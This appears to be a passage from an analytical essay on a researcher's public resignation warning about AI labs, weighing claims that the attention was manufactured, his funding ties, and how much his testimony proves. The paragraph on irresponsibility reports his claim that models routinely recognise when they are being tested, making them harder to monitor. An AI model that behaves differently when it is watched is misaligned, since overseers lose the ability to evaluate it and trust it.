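The journalist behind Obsolete thought it was impossible to fake a response on this scale. If an artificial campaign could get over 100 million views in a day, he argued, the AI industry would have used one to improve its own image. The industry has far more money than its critics, so this is a good argument against the idea that money bought the whole audience, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Research on cascades suggests that an early push can sometimes decide which of several similar posts takes off, so the first reposts could have mattered even though they account for a tiny fraction of the views.

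Coxon had denied in the thread that it was "a marketing stunt". He later told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so there was still some reason to suspect him of promoting the industry. But someone hoping to profit from those shares would be unlikely to accuse OpenAI of recklessness and suggest a ban on improving its products.

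Coxon had plans that publicity could help. He told TIME that he was inspired by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do similar work, explaining to the public what the next few years might bring. Goertzel cites the interview as proof of an agenda, but Coxon stated his plans openly, and they are unsurprising for someone who resigned to warn people.

According to paddo, nobody had answered the claims about his funding by 13 September. Coxon could have cleared up most of the dispute with a short statement on whether he had received the scholarship and who had known about the thread in advance.

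### What the ties mean for the warning

Goertzel's best point is about how much weight to give Coxon's testimony. A researcher who joins two labs with no fear of AI and leaves terrified has probably seen something alarming, but one who was already afraid might have left with the same opinion whatever he saw. A 2022 scholarship would therefore make Coxon's resignation somewhat less informative, but it could not make his warning false, because the danger from AI does not depend on who paid for his studies.

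Coxon's warning also contained several claims, and his background matters more to some than to others. The claim that people at the labs privately fear extinction is now well supported, since Hubinger confirmed it under his own name while employed at Anthropic. Hubinger's past at MIRI does not weaken this evidence, because the claim was about what people like him believe. His past is, however, a reason to doubt that he and Coxon independently concluded that AI is dangerous, since they may have read the same arguments years earlier.

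The accusation that both companies are acting irresponsibly has less support. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that it would have to cut corners later, and he thought an excessive fear of OpenAI and China was helping staff justify going faster. He also said models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. These are reasonable concerns, but readers who saw only the first post could easily have thought he was reporting misconduct he had witnessed.

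Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal estimate, not an experimental result. METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's existing models was low, but mainly because those models had limited capabilities. Coxon was warning about the models that come next.
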